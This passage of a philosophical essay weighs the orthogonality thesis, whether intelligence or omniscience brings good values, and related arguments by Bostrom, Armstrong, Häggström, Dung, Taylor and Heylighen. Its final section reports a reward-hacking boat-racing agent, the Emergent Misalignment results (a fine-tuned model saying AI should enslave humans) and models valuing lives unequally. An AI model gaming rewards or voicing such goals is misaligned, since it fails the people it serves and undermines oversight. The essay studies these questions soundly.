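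This makes the critic's position harder to defend, but a critic who thinks great intelligence always brings good values will accept that the designer would fail. In the same way, someone who thinks a square circle is impossible already expects that a million years of effort would not produce one.

Armstrong's argument about Oracles is harder to dismiss. An Oracle, in his sense, is a very intelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose the cousin owned one. He could ask what he should do to have the best chance of getting the farm, and then do it. He and the Oracle together would form a system that pursued the farm with superhuman skill. If no highly intelligent system could have the cousin's goal, either nobody could build an Oracle or nobody could use one for a bad purpose.

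The argument seems to work for intelligence as Bostrom defined it. It doesn't show that one mind could know everything and still have the cousin's goal, because the cousin knows only the answers he asked for. Even if the Oracle could answer every moral question correctly, the cousin might never ask one. Someone who thinks that moral knowledge motivates whoever has it can still agree that the cousin and his Oracle would be dangerous.

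In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the claim. Suppose rich aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. According to the weak form, there could therefore be an agent that made paperclips for their own sake. According to the strong form, this agent need not be complicated, inefficient or defective in any way, because making paperclips for their own sake is no harder than making them for the money.

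The strong form would be false if a mind could keep wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they were. Such a mind might plan less well than one that made paperclips for the money. Yudkowsky thinks the machine doesn't need to overlook anything. It works out how many paperclips each action would produce, which is an ordinary factual question. It never considers whether paperclips are better than people, so it does not conclude that they are.

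### Possible, easy or likely

A locksmith could devote her life to opening green doors. Nothing prevents it, but we would not expect to meet her. In the same way, three claims about intelligent machines with strange goals are easy to confuse:

- Such machines are possible.
- They are as easy to build as machines with decent goals.
- They are likely to exist.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that the language of the best-known papers encourages people to go from thinking such machines are possible to thinking they are likely. Its evidence that people are confused is weak. In one informal poll, 14 of 16 people thought the thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals, but in another, with different wording, 10 of 13 chose an answer about what is possible. Whatever the polls show, possibility doesn't imply likelihood. Someone who expects nearly all intelligent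 machines to be decent can accept that a few might not be, so Armstrong's list of what a critic must believe doesn't apply to them.

Bostrom warned in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goal may be possible without being easy to build. He also thought it would be easier to give a machine a simple goal, like making paperclips, than a human set of values. *Orthogonality is expensive* objects more generally that a system able to pursue any goal equally well would require far too many resources, so practical designs give up some of that generality to do particular things better. A machine's abilities would then partly reflect what its builders wanted it for.

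How likely such machines are also depends on the people who build them. Builders don't pick goals at random, and most of them would prefer not to destroy the world, though they might fail to give a machine the goal they intended. Counting possible goals doesn't show how often they would fail. So even if only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, we can't conclude, as some people do, that a machine's goal will almost certainly be among the others.

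### From intelligence to omniscience

According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence can go with any goal. This doesn't settle whether perfect knowledge would give a being the right values, because intelligence and omniscience are quite different. Intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is a skill, and a machine may have a great deal of it while knowing almost nothing outside its work. The being at the bedside knows every truth but may have no use for planning, since it can't save the child.

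The more important difference is that an omniscient being would know any moral truths there are. A defender of the thesis doesn't have to say whether a paperclip maker knows that killing people is wrong. But if moral realism is true, a defender of the parallel claim about omniscience has to argue that a being could know and fully understand that killing people is wrong and still kill them for their atoms.

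We also can't reach omniscience by imagining ever more intelligent machines. Suppose that for every level of intelligence there is a possible machine that wants only paperclips. Each of these machines still has more to learn, and something it hasn't learned might change what it wants. So it doesn't follow that a being with nothing left to learn could want only paperclips, just as it doesn't follow from every whole number being finite that there are finitely many of them.

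The inference also fails in the other direction, because someone could deny that omniscience guarantees good values without accepting the orthogonality thesis. They might think that clever minds usually come to want better things, but that some would learn everything there is to know without changing what they want.

### Goals that perfect knowledge rules out

An omniscient being can't have every goal that an intelligent one can. It already knows everything, so it can't set out to learn something new, solve a mystery, be surprised, or enjoy the suspense of a close race. Armstrong excluded goals that refer to an agent's own intelligence, and these goals are similar because they refer to the agent's own knowledge.

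The being may still wish for some of these things. It might envy a child opening a present and want to be surprised too. But it knows that it will never be surprised while it is omniscient, so it can't intend to be. If it could forget, it could plan a surprise for its future self, but then it would be planning to stop being omniscient.

| Final goal | What becomes of it if the being knows everything |
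|---|---|
| To learn something new or be surprised | The being can wish for this but can't achieve it |
| To know how many grains of sand are on Boracay | It has already achieved this |
| That nobody should ever know a certain secret | It has already failed, because it knows the secret |
| Always to do the opposite of what it foresees | It can't have this policy, because its forecasts would be false |
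| To make paperclips, own a farm or comfort a child | Knowledge doesn't rule this out, and success depends on its power |

Omniscience could leave the agents in two of Bostrom's examples with nothing to do. An omniscient sand counter already knows the total, so it has nothing left to do if its goal is to know it. If its goal is to go through the motions of counting, it can still do that. The same is true of the machine that calculates pi. The paperclip maker has as much to do as it had before it became omniscient.

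None of this helps the right-values claim much. Perfect knowledge rules out curiosity and suspense, which are mostly harmless, but not cruelty or greed. It even rules out some goals we admire, such as a scientist's wish to discover something. If it also rules out bad goals, it must do so because they are bad, not because they depend on ignorance.

### Two kinds of intelligence

The orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, is best known as a premise in an argument about the dangers of AI. The other premise is that machines may become far more intelligent than people and escape our control. The conclusion is that such machines might have goals that lead to our extinction. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept both premises but think that "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine that could escape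 our control would need general intelligence, like ours but greater. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching goals that one has already been given.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for playing the board game Go. People who fear AI suppose that the program could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it would win more often if it killed all its opponents. To have these thoughts, it has to look beyond the board, so Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also think that winning fairly is more honorable than bribery, or that some things are more important than Go. An adult playing chess with a small child can see that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a more intelligent machine couldn't do the same.

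Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the program could have all these thoughts. But it would judge any other goal by the only standard it has, which is winning at Go, and by that standard switching goals would usually be a mistake. He gives an exception in which a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless a paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises it a mountain of paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker would agree because this is the best way to get paperclips.

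Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), replies that the thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning. A machine might write better papers on ethics than anyone has before and still have no interest in acting on their conclusions. It could reconsider its goals but have no motive to change them.

People seem to change their final goals after thinking about them, and it isn't obvious why a machine would be different. Dung suggests that our most basic goals may be more like the drives for food and air, which nobody reasons their way out of. This seems right about hunger, since even a hunger striker still gets hungry. It is less convincing about a man who gives up a career in banking to become a nurse because he has come to think it matters more. A Humean will say that he always wanted to do something worthwhile and has only now learned how. Perhaps so,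 but then his basic goal, unlike the paperclip maker's, was already concerned with what is worthwhile.

These replies defeat the charge that the argument depends on an ambiguity, because both premises can use a single, instrumental sense of intelligence, as long as it includes the ability to think about ethics. But the replies also assume that a new goal can appeal to an agent only if it serves a goal the agent already has, which is very close to the Humean theory that Bostrom hoped to do without. If Thomas Nagel was right that recognizing a reason can itself produce a desire, the Go program might come to care about honor even if honor served none of its existing goals. Häggström admits that part of his case is circular for a similar reason. He assumes that a very intelligent machine could have a stable goal of making paperclips, which some moral realists deny.

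### Discovering morality as we discover mathematics

Some moral realists argue that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is good in the way that it discovers mathematics:

1. A machine intelligent enough to overpower humanity would know a great deal of mathematics.
2. Nobody can see or touch numbers, so the machine must have learned these truths by reasoning.
3. Moral truths are also truths that a mind can learn by reasoning.
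4. So the machine would learn them too.
5. A rational agent that knows what is good pursues it.
6. So the machine, if it is rational, would pursue what is good.

The comparison with mathematics has some force, since it would be odd for a mind to be brilliant at every kind of reasoning except one. But a person who denies a theorem can usually be led into a contradiction, and the same isn't obviously true of someone who denies that suffering matters. Gibbard's Caligula, who wants as much suffering as possible, seems consistent. If reasoning works mainly by removing inconsistencies, it may lead different minds to different moral views, each internally consistent. A realist can answer that reasoning also gives us insight into new truths, as when someone suddenly sees that a pain is just as bad on a Tuesday as on any other day. Whether everyone who thought hard enough would have the same insights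 is much the same question as whether fully informed people would converge.

We can skip the first four steps for an omniscient being, since it has nothing to discover. The argument then depends on its fifth step, which again raises the question of whether knowing what is good makes one want it.

Häggström lists three conditions for every very intelligent machine to become moral: there must be moral truths, the machine must be able to learn them, and learning them must compel it to act on them. He calls the combination a "tall order", though he thinks it may be true. Philosophers are divided about parts of it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 percent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 percent favored internalism about moral motivation, and 45 percent favored externalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely to be externalists, so fewer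 may hold both realism and internalism than these figures suggest.

Dung also argues that internalism would not protect us even if it were true. If a machine said killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strict internalist would deny that it was making real moral judgments, as with the psychopathic offenders, but this would not prevent the killing.

This reply is a good defense of the orthogonality thesis, but it doesn't work for omniscience. A machine that makes no sincere moral judgments can still be extremely intelligent, but if there are moral truths, it doesn't know them and so isn't omniscient. Strict internalism therefore implies that every omniscient being is moved, at least a little, by what is good. The drawback, as with Aristotle's view of practical wisdom, is that we can't then explain why a being cares by saying that it knows everything.

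### Values that change as knowledge grows

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor (2024) rejects the view that intelligence and goals vary independently. She also rejects the opposite view, that all minds come to want the same thing as they grow more intelligent, because an intelligent paperclip maker seems perfectly coherent. She thinks most minds don't divide neatly into a part that holds values and a part that becomes more intelligent. An animal whose brain is too simple for social life will probably not have the values of a social animal, and one that can't do mathematics won't care about elegant proofs.

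Learning can also force an agent to reinterpret what it already wants. Suppose a king wants two distant bells to ring at the same moment. Then he learns from the theory of relativity that whether they ring together depends on how the observer is moving. He has to decide what he wanted, and he can't work it out from his old wish, because he formed it assuming that the answer was the same for every observer. Taylor thinks that a growing intelligence would face many such changes, and that no translation of its old values into new terms would be perfectly faithful.

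One of Taylor's readers replied that the weak form of the thesis survives. A mind that describes the world accurately could in principle have any consistent set of preferences over the world as it describes it. This seems correct, and it is compatible with most of what she says. Her examples show that some goals require a certain amount of understanding, but they don't show that understanding removes the others. Knowing the physics doesn't determine whether the king will want the bells to ring together as seen from his palace or lose interest in bells.

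An omniscient being would never have to revise its values in this way, because it would have no theories left to replace. It could not want anything that made sense only if a false theory were true. This limits its goals, but the cousin's desire for the farm doesn't rest on any mistake about physics.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues more boldly that no realistic intelligence could keep its knowledge and values separate. An agent can't examine every consequence of everything it might do. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, has roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. So an agent has to ignore nearly everything, and in his view it needs values to select what is worth attention. Evolution gave living things many values of this kind, including tastes, fears and attachments, which guide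 them without calculation. A machine with one overriding goal would have nothing to guide it and would get lost in the possibilities.

Heylighen thinks that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, avoid this problem by learning from human writing, where facts and values are mixed together. When such a model continues the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it is far more likely to produce "wrong" than "a motor sport". He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these systems.

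The best reply is that a rule about what to notice doesn't have to be a final goal. Chess programs don't examine 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences either. They learn to concentrate on promising positions, and they beat every human player with winning as their only goal. A paperclip maker could likewise learn many habits of attention, such as watching for rust, prices and angry neighbors because they affect paperclips, without needing many final goals. Heylighen could answer that chess is a closed world, and that learned shortcuts won't work as well where anything might turn out to matter. That may make single-minded machines harder to build, but it doesn't show that they are impossible.

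Peter Railton has suggested, more cautiously, that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, so it would be hard to remove a machine's moral sense without damaging its intelligence. Dung points out that this is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since a machine that is hard to build is still possible. If Railton is right, however, dangerous machines would be less likely.

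We can't learn much about omniscience from either version. A being that knows everything doesn't search through possibilities or decide what to ignore. If values are shortcuts for minds that can't consider everything, an omniscient being might need fewer of them than we do.

### What trained systems have wanted so far

People's expectations of intelligent machines are a poor guide to what goals such machines would have. In 2025 the psychologists Simon Myers and Jim Everett reported that people trusted moral advice less when it came from an AI than from a human, and that they expected an AI to be more utilitarian, meaning more willing to harm one person for a greater overall benefit. We may learn from these results how people will treat AI advisers, but we have to study the machines themselves to learn what goals they pursue.

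Dung finds some support for the thesis in reinforcement learning, a method of training in which a system tries things and receives a numerical reward for some of the results. Engineers can choose almost any reward, provided it isn't too rare, and the system gets better at earning it. In an example that OpenAI published in 2016, a program learned to play a boat-racing game in which hitting targets earned points. The boat kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players on average. The program became very skilled at something nobody wanted, and its goal did not improve as a result.

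The orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect this, but a boat that circles in a video game understands nothing about racing. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of real problems from any reward. It is also unclear whether the reward a system receives in training is the same as its goal. A dog that learned to sit for biscuits may also come to like sitting or pleasing its owner.

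Language models know much more about the world, including what people have written about right and wrong. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models of different sizes to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500. They looked for a set of utilities, like the surgeon's numbers for recovery and deafness, that would explain each model's choices. Such numbers fitted the choices of larger models better. Larger models were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the largest this happened less than 1 percent of the time. More capable models also had utilities that were more alike.

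This is the nearest thing to evidence that intelligent minds converge, but companies train large models on much of the same text, which may explain the agreement more simply. The values the models shared were also not always good. Some models valued the lives of people from some countries more than those of people from others. The researchers also made the models pick one of two outcomes, and a model forced to choose may show a consistent leaning without caring much about either.

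Jan Betley and colleagues reported a very different result in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant, asked for computer code, writes code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or malicious answers about 20 percent of the time, and some of its answers were that AI should enslave human beings. The original model gave no such answers. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared, even though the code was the same.

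Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) soon produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice. They also found it in much smaller models, some of which gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. A group at OpenAI traced the effect partly to a pattern of internal activity associated with villainous characters, and found that training on a few hundred examples of good behavior undid most of the damage.

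These experiments support Taylor and Heylighen in one way. If the models' values were separate items on a list, training a model to write bad code should have changed only how it wrote code. Instead, much else changed too, as though the model had learned what sort of character to be. But the experiments count against the idea that a mind trained on human writing will keep its decent values. The altered model had learned from the same books and conversations as the original and could presumably still have explained why slavery is wrong, yet a small amount of further training changed what it recommended.

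Results like these are evidence of how likely intelligent machines are to have good values. If larger models kept turning out kinder, even when their makers did nothing to encourage it, we would have some reason to expect the same of the next one. Such results can't show what is true of every possible mind, though. One clear example of a brilliant machine with a terrible final goal would prove that such minds are possible, but a thousand decent machines would not prove them impossible, because engineers have tried only a few designs and have trained most of their language models on human writing. To separate the effect of intelligence from the effect of that writing, researchers would need very capable systems trained on something else, and even those systems would know only a tiny part of what an omniscient being would know.
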